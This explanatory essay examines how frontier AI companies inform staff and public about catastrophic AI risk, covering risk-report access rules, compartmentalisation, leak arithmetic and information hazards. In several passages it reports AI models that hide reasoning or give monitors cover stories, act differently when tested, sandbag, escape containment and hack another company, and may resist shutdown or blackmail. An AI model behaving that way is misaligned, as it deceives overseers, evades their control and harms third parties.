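# Who is told about AI existential risk: the public, AI company staff, and the reasons information is held back

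## What is kept from whom: the background

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have warned publicly since at least 2023 that the technology could cause human extinction, and they have continued to build it. It is less clear how far the warning has reached the people it concerns, including the thousands of employees who sell the models, write software around them, guard the premises or run the payroll. The companies may in some cases keep their real concerns from people who do not specialise in safety, as is commonly suspected, but people also fail to learn things for many reasons that involve no decision to withhold them. Testing the suspicion means asking which information is missing, who lacks it, and why.

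### The danger in question

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, that may fall short of that. Laws define catastrophic risk by thresholds, which can be far below extinction. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Anthropic has proposed an AI safety bill that would apply from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An employee can therefore receive an accurate briefing on "catastrophic risk" that never mentions extinction. Anthropic used both terms in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that, according to the filing, AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse,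 copy or weaponise them or let them run with a high degree of autonomy.

Misuse means that a person does harm with a model that works as its makers intended. Anthropic's examples in the filing were cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, and the company said it runs guardrails and trusted-access programmes to block them. The main worry is that a model may let someone with a motive but no training do what used to take a specialist. Customers are also hard to police. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. That probably includes rival laboratories training on the model's answers, which is a commercial problem rather than a catastrophic one, but the figure gives an idea of how much unwanted use gets past the rules.

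Loss of control happens when a model pursues something its makers did not intend and they fail to notice or cannot stop it, which can occur without any user meaning harm. In the first of the 88 risk factors in its filing, quoted by Mint, Anthropic wrote that its models have behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again ("misaligned" means at odds with what developers or users wanted). It also wrote that models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The argument that AI could cause extinction, though, is mostly about models more capable than today's. Anthropic already uses its models to help build their successors. Taken to its limit, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. Flaws could then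 pass from one generation to the next, and progress could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", in the filing's words, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% because of what may come after them, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

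In the concentration-of-power route, the models obey, but they obey too few people. A government or company with enough capable AI could do without many of the officials, soldiers and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and those people would lose their power to refuse. Anthropic raised part of this risk in the filing, where it wrote about governments using AI for surveillance. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called wealth concentration "that will break society" something to worry about. The company's opponents have cited a fuller version of the warning. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement against the share offering in November 2026. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports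 that they credited Anthropic with the warning that self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control", and accused it of racing to build that AI first. The subject is probably awkward for a frontier AI company, because it could come to hold such power itself.

### From the 2023 statement to autumn 2026

The best-known public warning dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, beside the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained that the public "deserves to know what the stakes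 are", in an email quoted by Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. The main events after that:

- June 2024: current and former OpenAI employees warn of catastrophic risk in an open letter, "A Right to Warn", which has an entry in the OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight*.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigns from Anthropic and publishes his letter (Financial Express).
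- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that some of its models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company (The Irish Times).
- Late July 2026: more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies sign a petition for a mechanism to slow development, according to Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI presents its model Astra, an event that opens the sequence in Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026).
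- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic with a public warning (Cyprus Mail).
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower development; Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis back him (The Irish Times).
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic submits Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.
- 22 November 2026: Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warns that humanity may lose control of superintelligent AI, as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.
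- 24 November 2026: Axios publishes the fears of staff about unreleased models, in a report by Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

### Who works at a frontier AI company

Anthropic employed about 5,300 people on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. At least four in five of them therefore joined within those 21 months. The founding staff may have learned from one another informally, but most of the present workforce had to learn some other way. What information employees can see depends largely on their jobs, though companies restrict access differently and outsiders know little about those restrictions.

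Executives and the board decide what to train and what to release. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the company's directors. The statement also says that the founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. People at this level would normally see test results before a release, reports of serious incidents, and the company's plans, but they see much of it in summaries written by others. Several employees of frontier companies told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. If those employees are right, some information fails to reach executives, just as some fails to reach staff.

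Safety researchers test models for dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour, and read the raw transcripts. Capability researchers make the models more capable, so they often know what the next one can do before anybody has tested it for danger. They can be well informed, or alarmed, without being safety specialists. At Anthropic, Coxon trained new models on very large amounts of data.

Security staff protect the company's systems, premises, secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves. In its filing, Anthropic described state-backed hackers, impostors who take jobs under false identities, and employees whom outsiders pressure for data, according to CBS News. A guard or a network engineer can do most of this work without knowing what the model can do. But once the model itself may be the intruder, an unusual entry in an access log is safety evidence, and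 the person reading it may not recognize it as such.

Product, sales and operations staff deal mainly with released models, customers, launch dates and the approved wording on safety. One exception is an administrative post at Anthropic, described in The Business Times, that involved managing company leaders' calendars. Someone in such a post may know which meetings suddenly became urgent without knowing why. Contractors usually see the least. They might be given a batch of answers to grade, for example, but not be invited to the staff meeting where someone explains what the grades are for.

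Internal deployment, a company's own use of a model before or without public release, involves more than one of these groups. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint, and Mills reports a debate at OpenAI and Anthropic about reserving future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did so, an ordinary engineer could work all day with a system that no outsider has examined.

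### Four kinds of information

"Information about risk" covers at least four things: the general argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, test results on a particular model, incidents in which a model did harm or nearly did, and plans or forecasts, such as the date by which a company expects AI to do its own research.

Companies can easily disclose the general argument that AI poses an existential risk, because it names no product and commits nobody to anything. A company that sells shares in the United States has to describe its risks to investors anyway. Anthropic devoted 93 pages to them, compared with 38 for SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, according to Boston 25 News. But the commentator thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Anthropic also seems to raise the argument when hiring.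 It reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares fell to zero. The Free Press Journal took that story from two other outlets, and the only candidate who described the interview was anonymous.

Test results are different, and Mills reports the clearest case. More than two dozen sources told her that OpenAI and Anthropic hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that internal tests had found these models hard or even impossible to contain, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the monitors. These findings came from unnamed staff, while in the same period Altman and Anthropic's alignment lead were warning about fast development under their own names. The company replies she prints concern policy. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements, and Anthropic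 said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". This is weaker evidence of concealment than it first looks, because the sources are anonymous. A company may also publish its results when it releases the model, though it may never publish them if the model stays internal.

A company can acknowledge a type of incident without describing any specific case. Anthropic says in its filing that models "have in the past behaved" in misaligned ways, but gives no date, victim or cause. An employee who has read only that statement could not tell whether an incident had affected the system she works on. Companies do sometimes give details, as OpenAI did about the incident involving Hugging Face.

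When critics accuse AI companies of saying different things in public and in private, it is most often about the companies' plans. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of self-improving AI in public while "in private" they boast of it to investors as a competitive advantage. Anthropic did not immediately respond. The charge of secrecy is hard to reconcile with the company's share filing, which anyone could read by late October. As thezvi reads it, the filing presents recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and shows that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. That leaves a difference in tone between audiences, which is worth knowing about but is not the same as a hidden plan. A company could still disclose the goal and keep its internal timetable to itself.

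### Four causes of not knowing

A person who lacks a piece of information usually cannot tell why. It helps to ask whether anyone who had the information decided not to pass it on, and whether she would have received it if she had asked.

Withholding is deliberate when someone decides to keep information back. The motive may be respectable, since some true information is dangerous to spread, a danger usually called an information hazard. Suppose a test finds that an unreleased model gives usable help with a lethal pathogen. The head of testing restricts the result to six people, and when a product manager asks how things are going, he tells her that testing is on schedule.

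Compartmentalisation is the practice of dividing a project so that each group knows only its own part. It rests on the need-to-know rule, under which people receive sensitive information only if their task requires it. Suppose one team learns that a model behaves better when it detects a test. A second team, unaware of this, gives the same model wide permissions on the company's servers because it did so well in the tests. Someone at the company knows each fact, and nobody has lied. But someone also decided how to divide the work, and a manager who divides it in order to hide a particular finding is withholding that finding.

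People in one field may not understand the terms used in another. In another invented example, a safety researcher writes to all staff that the new model shows "evaluation awareness and some sandbagging". A security engineer reads it and goes back to work. If the message had said that the model may hide what it can do when people test it, he would have asked which of his own checks he could still trust. Asking would have worked here, but he didn't know there was anything to ask. Real cases are hard to isolate. Financial Express quotes Coxon, who had worked at both companies, as writing that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That could be because they didn't understand the terms, but they may also have heard the argument and found it unconvincing. The quote is also one man's impression of a large workforce.

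Self-silencing happens when a person keeps a concern from her colleagues. In a hypothetical example, an account manager seven weeks into the job thinks a customer's plan is dangerous, but she says nothing because everyone senior in the meeting looks calm. Her director has the same worry and also hides it because the others look calm.

There is good evidence that something like this happened across the field. In the preamble to the 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Three years later Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said that people had been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme", in a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished. But the silence was partial,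 since employees at Anthropic had been talking freely to each other while holding back from outsiders. When Coxon resigned, one of them wrote in a group chat that "it's what we've all been saying", and that the only change was that the public could now hear it. The article is mostly about researchers, so it is poor evidence on whether a salesperson or a guard at the same company had heard any of it.

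## How AI companies tell their own staff about catastrophic risk

Anthropic employees exchanged messages with each other after Jacob Coxon resigned. Frontier AI companies also inform their staff through official channels, including staff meetings, leaders' essays, training, written risk reports and incident notices. In chats and meetings, people mostly share opinions and plans. Companies share test results in documents and decide who can open them, so an employee can hear about extinction risk every week without ever seeing a test result.

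### Meetings, messages and essays

The best-documented staff meeting took place at OpenAI in September 2026, in the week of Coxon's resignation. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow development alongside its rivals, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. The Irish Times attributes this to two people who attended, and Bloomberg had reported the meeting earlier. The attendees' account doesn't say how many employees were there. It also includes no test results, so it is unclear whether employees learned what had led Altman to his position. An executive who expects the press to report his remarks within days also has a good reason not to tell staff about an unreleased model's worst results.

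Much of the discussion that week was among employees. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed Coxon's posts in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to a dozen employees, and many of them wanted to organise. Nine people said staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered in a similar way after the July attack on Hugging Face. Six said some workers were now pressing top executives for a pause. Employees speak candidly in these settings, but access depends on whom they know. A payroll clerk who joined in August, for example, is unlikely to be invited to an encrypted chat or a dinner. People in the chats also can't easily tell a test result from a rumour about one.

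Employees can read about catastrophic risk in their chief executive's public essays. Amodei's 3,800-word essay of 12 September was available to employees, investors and competitors on the same day. Altman had written in a 2023 blog post that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". It is hard to claim that a company hides the general argument from its staff when its chief executive has made it publicly. But employees learn no more from such an essay than the public does. A salesperson at Anthropic could know that Amodei wanted slower progress without knowing whether the model she was selling had done anything to worry him.

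### Who may read the risk reports

AI companies formally report test results to staff through a safety framework, their published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on a Risk Report that Anthropic undertakes to publish every three to six months. The company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide whether development or deployment goes ahead. They send it "promptly" to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway.

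Anthropic may remove passages for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets, to keep dangerous details from people who would exploit them, or to protect someone's privacy. What the rest of the company may read has changed twice in 2026:

| Version of the policy | What regular-clearance staff receive | What a smaller group receives |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Summaries, without highly sensitive information | Minimally redacted reports, for "a subset of staff" |
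| 3.0 (February 2026) | Unredacted Risk Reports | No separate provision |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Minimally redacted Risk Reports | Unredacted Risk Reports, for at least 200 employees |

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a Capability Report argued that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold, and a Safeguards Report argued that the protections were adequate. Anthropic promised most staff summaries of both reports and gave fuller copies to those who could help it spot technical safety problems. In version 3.0, it instead promised all regular-clearance staff the unredacted text, a promise that stayed in place for four and a half months.

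Anthropic explains in the changelog for version 3.4 that some information may be both "material to our risk assessment" and sensitive enough to justify more compartmentalisation, especially as the company grows. It therefore accepts that most of its employees may lack information relevant to how dangerous its models are. This is deliberate withholding, although Anthropic announced it and gave a respectable reason. The rule is still more open than the one in version 2.2 if "minimally redacted" means what it seems to mean, but Anthropic sets no limit on the redactions.

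Anthropic does not specify who picks the 200 employees who receive the unredacted report, or whether any must come from outside research. Two hundred is just under 4% of its roughly 5,300 employees, although it is a minimum and the true number may be much higher. The selection matters because Anthropic counts on these employees as a check, noting that they can object if the public version leaves out too much. Other employees are in a weaker position to object. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version, but makes no such promise about the version for staff. An engineer could read the staff version without noticing that a paragraph is missing, though she could probably find out by comparing it with the public one.

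Anthropic shares its plans more widely than its findings. All full-time employees can see its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its goals for security, alignment and other protections. By that wording, contractors get only the redacted public version.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group can recommend release, further testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's determinations. It says determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves unclear who settles the cases the group does not see. All the people in this process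 are leaders or directors, so it does not show who is told about the decisions afterwards.

These rules may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its internal practice. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, some of which dated from 2023.

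At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, and a separate council on artificial general intelligence brings together Google's senior managers and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). Research and projects go to a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer and a vice-president, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. In April the company added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment. The reviewers also noted that this was the only version so far to appear without a press release. This is a minor point, but employees outside the safety team can learn about rule changes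 from press releases.

### From a test result to an ordinary employee

In the summer of 2026, before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI evaluated it internally and found large advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, which is programming that a model carries out over many steps by itself. The company compared these results with its threshold for "critical" cyber capability. A model crosses that threshold if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not classified Astra as critical but concluded that it could not rule this out. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and made the finding public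 in early August.

The last step, informing employees who had no part in the decision, is harder to see. Some of them probably learned that something was wrong when their own work stopped. Later in August OpenAI also paused part of its training. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, as saying that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the training runs met the new requirements. A researcher whose training run was blocked would have good reason to ask why, but an account manager could have first read about Astra in the news, at the same time as his customers. Help Net Security's account leaves open whether OpenAI told him any earlier.

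Anthropic's rules allow a closer look at where a finding could stall. Suppose that evaluators find that a model already in use inside the company hides some of its actions from the monitors. Under version 3.4 the finding would move roughly as follows:

1. Specialists assess the behaviour and write it up. Anthropic sets no deadline for this.
2. The company determines whether the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. The policy does not name the person who makes this determination.
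3. If they do, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days.
4. The finding goes into the next Risk Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve and pass to the board and the trust.
5. At least 200 employees receive the full report and the other regular-clearance staff receive the minimally redacted one. Here too there is no deadline.

Anthropic therefore has a deadline for informing the public but none for informing its staff. Employees can read whatever Anthropic publishes, so the 30-day deadline helps them too, but the 30 days start when the company reaches a conclusion, not when the evaluators see the result. The promise to share with staff also covers only final Risk Reports, so it does not entitle employees to see drafts or the full text behind a 30-day analysis. These limits matter more if companies start to reserve their best models for internal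 use.

The 30-day rule might not apply if the same model, still only in internal use, turned out to give strong help with biological weapons. For models that the company has not released, both the rule and the required contents of the Risk Report cover only misalignment and the automation of AI research. In version 3.0, Anthropic had counted risks from any of the policy's capability thresholds. The narrower rule has a fair justification, since a model that only employees can use is of little help to an outside attacker, but this no longer holds if someone steals the model. The people whose job is to prevent that theft would have a strong interest in the finding.

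### Training, incidents and questions from staff

Anthropic's published commitments on staff training are about security. Version 2.2 of its policy described mandatory periodic training for all employees in secure practices, such as using strong passwords and configuring systems properly. Its October 2024 plans also included education on insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or sabotages something) and a programme to encourage employees to report it. An employee could learn from both courses that the model weights are valuable, but not why their theft might be catastrophic. Version 3.4 contains no commitment to teach staff the policy itself. Anthropic may do so anyway, since a policy of this kind lists the company's commitments, not everything it does.

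Staff sometimes get a document before the public does. Anthropic gave employees its revised rules on reporting breaches of the policy in February 2026 and published an updated version on 24 March. On 10 February it published what it called the "external-facing version" of a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, wording that suggests at least some employees had a fuller version.

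Such advance notice is harder to document for incidents. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to prepare procedures for emergencies, such as a security incident involving model weights, and to run exercises. The governance commitments in version 3.4 include neither an equivalent promise nor a duty to notify staff when something goes wrong. If an employee reports a breach of the policy, and Anthropic confirms both the breach and a material safety risk, it must notify the board and may notify the public, but the rule does not mention other staff.

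OpenAI's November post, published after the Hugging Face attack, shows how a public post can inform a company's own staff as an internal notice would. In it, OpenAI said it now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and that it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. An OpenAI accountant who uses such a model for her spreadsheets can learn from the post that the company monitors it, and why. The post alone doesn't show whether she had already heard this at work.

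Information can also spread because an employee asks or objects. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Max Tegmark, sent AI companies a questionnaire on how they treat staff who raise concerns. OpenAI answered that its whistleblowing function can investigate senior managers without anyone's approval and can consult the company's own AI experts. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the function needs management's approval to investigate and has no arrangement for consulting AI experts. Neither company had set a time limit for acknowledging a report or telling the employee the outcome. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer.

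OpenAI, unlike xAI, listed exclusion from meetings or information among the forms of retaliation its policy forbids. xAI's policy explicitly covers reports that the company is misleading outsiders or that its public claims differ from its internal practice, an option OpenAI did not tick. Both companies filled in the form about themselves, so their answers are evidence of what the policies promise, not of what happens to people who use them.

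Anthropic has committed to a somewhat firmer test, in which an outside firm reviews about once a year whether the company has followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could check whether staff received the reports, but not whether the reports contained enough information, because the review covers only procedure. When Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy, it admitted a few small lapses, all concerning testing, such as a round of evaluations that finished three days late.

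### Security staff

In 2022 Anthropic's security team consisted of two people, Ben Mann and Jeffrey Ladish, who both did the job part-time. Filan's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* introduces Ladish as someone who helped to build the team. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, Ladish remembered it as a nervous time because the company was so far from being able to keep out state-backed hackers. He left in 2022, so he described what followed as an outsider. As he understood it, by early 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google, and was due to double soon.

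Ladish, at least, already knew about catastrophic risk. In 2022 he and Lennart Heim had written an article about which of the world's big problems information security might help to solve. In his talk he linked security work to extinction. Anyone who has a model's weights, including a thief, can remove its safety training, as his group did with Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Developers' plans for controlling a very powerful model depend on the developer being careful. People willing to steal such a model are unlikely to be careful with it, so a theft could cause the disaster the developer was trying to avoid.

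A security engineer who accepts this argument would aim for a higher level of security. Ladish used a five-level scale, on which level 3 keeps out well-resourced criminals and level 5 keeps out the most capable states when they make the company a priority. He guessed that most laboratories were then between levels 2 and 3. He thought commercial interest alone might lead a company to reach level 3 or perhaps 4, because the weights are valuable property, but not level 5, which he guessed might take about a third of an AI company's budget. An engineer who believes she is guarding trade secrets could therefore think she had done her job well and still leave the weights exposed to the most capable states.

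It is uncertain whether Anthropic taught its later recruits this argument. Ladish, who wanted more engineers to understand the danger, mentioned that Clinton, the company's security chief, "ran a great reading group to train security engineers". He mentioned it alongside a gathering of about 100 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and did not specify what the group read or whether its members worked at Anthropic. The remark shows that Clinton spent time teaching, but it is poor evidence that the group studied extinction.

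Anthropic's written rules cover the size of its security team and the controls the team should run. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected its higher security standard to require 5% to 10% of employees. At the September 2026 headcount, that would be 265 to 530 people, but Anthropic must now give the unredacted Risk Report to only 200 or more employees. Security engineers are obvious candidates to receive it, but the company could meet this minimum and still give many of them only the redacted version.

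Security engineers increasingly need to know about the risks from their company's models. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including "AI systems themselves". To spot a misbehaving model in those logs, a security engineer would need to know what evaluators have already seen it do, which they record in the Risk Report, among other places. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes (the closed environments in which it trains and tests them), and the engineers who maintain those sandboxes almost certainly understand why.

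## The case for telling only those who need to know

Defenders of rules like Anthropic's limit on who may read its unredacted Risk Reports start from the fact that each additional person who knows a secret is another person through whom it can get out. She may talk too freely at a dinner, sell what she knows to a rival, or open an infected attachment on the laptop where she keeps her notes. A foreign intelligence service may pressure her by threatening her parents, who still live under its government. Defenders also argue that some true information about AI does harm when the wrong people have it, however they get it.

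### How the chance of a leak grows

Suppose n people know a secret, each leaks it with probability p in a given year, and one person's leak doesn't affect whether anyone else leaks. The chance that all of them stay silent for the year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The middle column below gives the chance of at least one leak for an assumed p of 0.1%, or an average of one leaker per thousand people each year.

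| People who know | Yearly chance of a leak if leaks are independent | The same if all leaks fall in one bad year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 8.7% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 10.0% |

If leaks are independent, a company that tells 2,000 people should expect the secret to leak within a year. The risk also grows with time. If 200 people have to keep a secret for five years instead of one, the chance of a leak rises from 18% to 63%. For 2,000 people to be as safe as 20, each would have to be about a hundred times less likely to leak, and it is doubtful that any vetting can achieve that.

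Conjecture, a small AI safety company in London, did the same kind of calculation for its own staff. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) calculates the chance that a group of 30 people keeps all of the company's dangerous secrets. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping them, the group has a 74% chance. At 95% the group's chance falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Conjecture concluded that if it shared secrets with everyone in the company, "they will leak out". A leak is likely if each person's reliability is 95% or 90%, but at 99% the group would usually keep its secrets.

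People at one company share managers, software and grievances, so their leaks are unlikely to be independent. An unpopular decision could anger many of them at once, and one stolen password to a shared folder could expose what all of them know. The last column of the table keeps the average rate at 0.1% but assumes that all the leaks happen in one bad year in ten, when each person leaks with probability 1%. The risk for 2,000 people drops from 86.5% to 10%, because the leaks now happen together and the secret is out after the first one. Under that assumption, a company can reduce its risk a lot by preventing bad years, for instance by treating its staff well, but very little by cutting the list from 2,000 names to 200. Real companies probably lie somewhere between the two columns.

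The rate may also change with the size of the group, since a person has more reason to fear that investigators will find her if she is one of 20 than if she is one of 2,000. But spies look for whoever knows most, and those people are on even the shortest list.

### When true information is dangerous

The calculation treats all secrets alike, although the loss of some would hardly matter. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing them comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He classified information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard involves specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer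 needs. Even a demonstration that something is possible can help imitators, because they then know they are not wasting their time.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. An attacker has many ways to do harm and must search for the most effective. Defenders who mostly discuss their own worst weaknesses do part of that search for him. If they talk mostly about viral weapons, for example, he learns that viruses deserve more of his time than explosives. At an AI company, a memo ranking the five requests that the model's safeguards handle worst would be about as useful to someone trying to get around the safeguards as to the team repairing them.

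Bostrom also described a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which what a person knows makes her a target. A blackmailer has little reason to target a guard who doesn't know how to reach the model weights. Managers can therefore argue that telling employees less protects them, although this works only if outsiders realise how little the employees know.

Bostrom did not make a general case for secrecy. He thought people should often do nothing about an information hazard, because the benefits of the information may far outweigh the harm and because ignorance has dangers too. When the danger comes from partial information, giving out more may be the remedy. Clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it can infer that the idea is valuable. Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, turned it into a bestseller. Bostrom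 also quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that among insiders "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status", which gives them a personal reason to see publication as a threat. Someone on a list of 200 might enjoy being on it and oppose a longer one for that reason.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, put such ideas into practice in November 2018. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, its executive director, announced that the institute would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to have a specific safety benefit. AI researchers routinely post their papers publicly, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction so far.

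MIRI was looking for a clearer theory of how to build AI that pursues the goals its makers choose, and it could not tell in advance what else such a theory might make possible. Soares compared the possible insights to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, makes results more trustworthy but does not speed up a computer. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should spread them as widely as it could. But researchers relied on probability theory when they invented modern machine learning, so if the insights were more like probability theory, publishing them could speed up the development of the systems MIRI feared.

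The secrecy was also meant to make the researchers bolder. Soares reported that many of them had shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through. They could think more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a lengthy process. He said the policy let researchers share an idea with colleagues before judging its danger. MIRI closed itself to outsiders partly so that its own staff could talk to each other, which is a different use of secrecy from need-to-know among employees.

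Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and raise money, and he thought other researchers might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. He still expected MIRI's research to go significantly faster overall. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to make it their main work. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory, and he did not list secrecy as a possible cause. MIRI did not have the trouble raising money that he had expected. Donors gave it about $6.4 million that year, and it decided that it didn't need a formal fundraiser.

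Outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy slowed the research. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related complaint that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI has tried, or how it failed. Another group could spend two years repeating a failed approach without realising it.

MIRI kept its methods from almost everyone, but it was open about the danger and wanted as many people as possible to hear its warning. When it announced that its research would be private, it also called advanced AI a likely cause of existential catastrophe. By 2023 it had turned towards policy and public communication, which it expected to prioritise over research from then on, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Its staff had found the public and policymakers more receptive than they expected, and many non-specialists'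 first reactions "quite reasonable and grounded".

### Conjecture's secrets among colleagues

Conjecture went further than MIRI's announcement and wrote rules for secrecy between its own employees. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, while looser groups may know about a private one and anyone may know about a public one. Each secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, and existing members can object to a new name. Members should share the information by word of mouth where possible. Ideally, employees who don't need to know wouldn't learn how many secret projects exist. One "infohazard coordinator" has access to everything. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, later of ControlAI, held this role.

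The policy covers code and techniques that train networks faster. It also covers the fact that Conjecture is using, or even interested in, a technique from the published literature. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because anyone can read about the technique, but outsiders don't know that a capable team thinks it is worth using.

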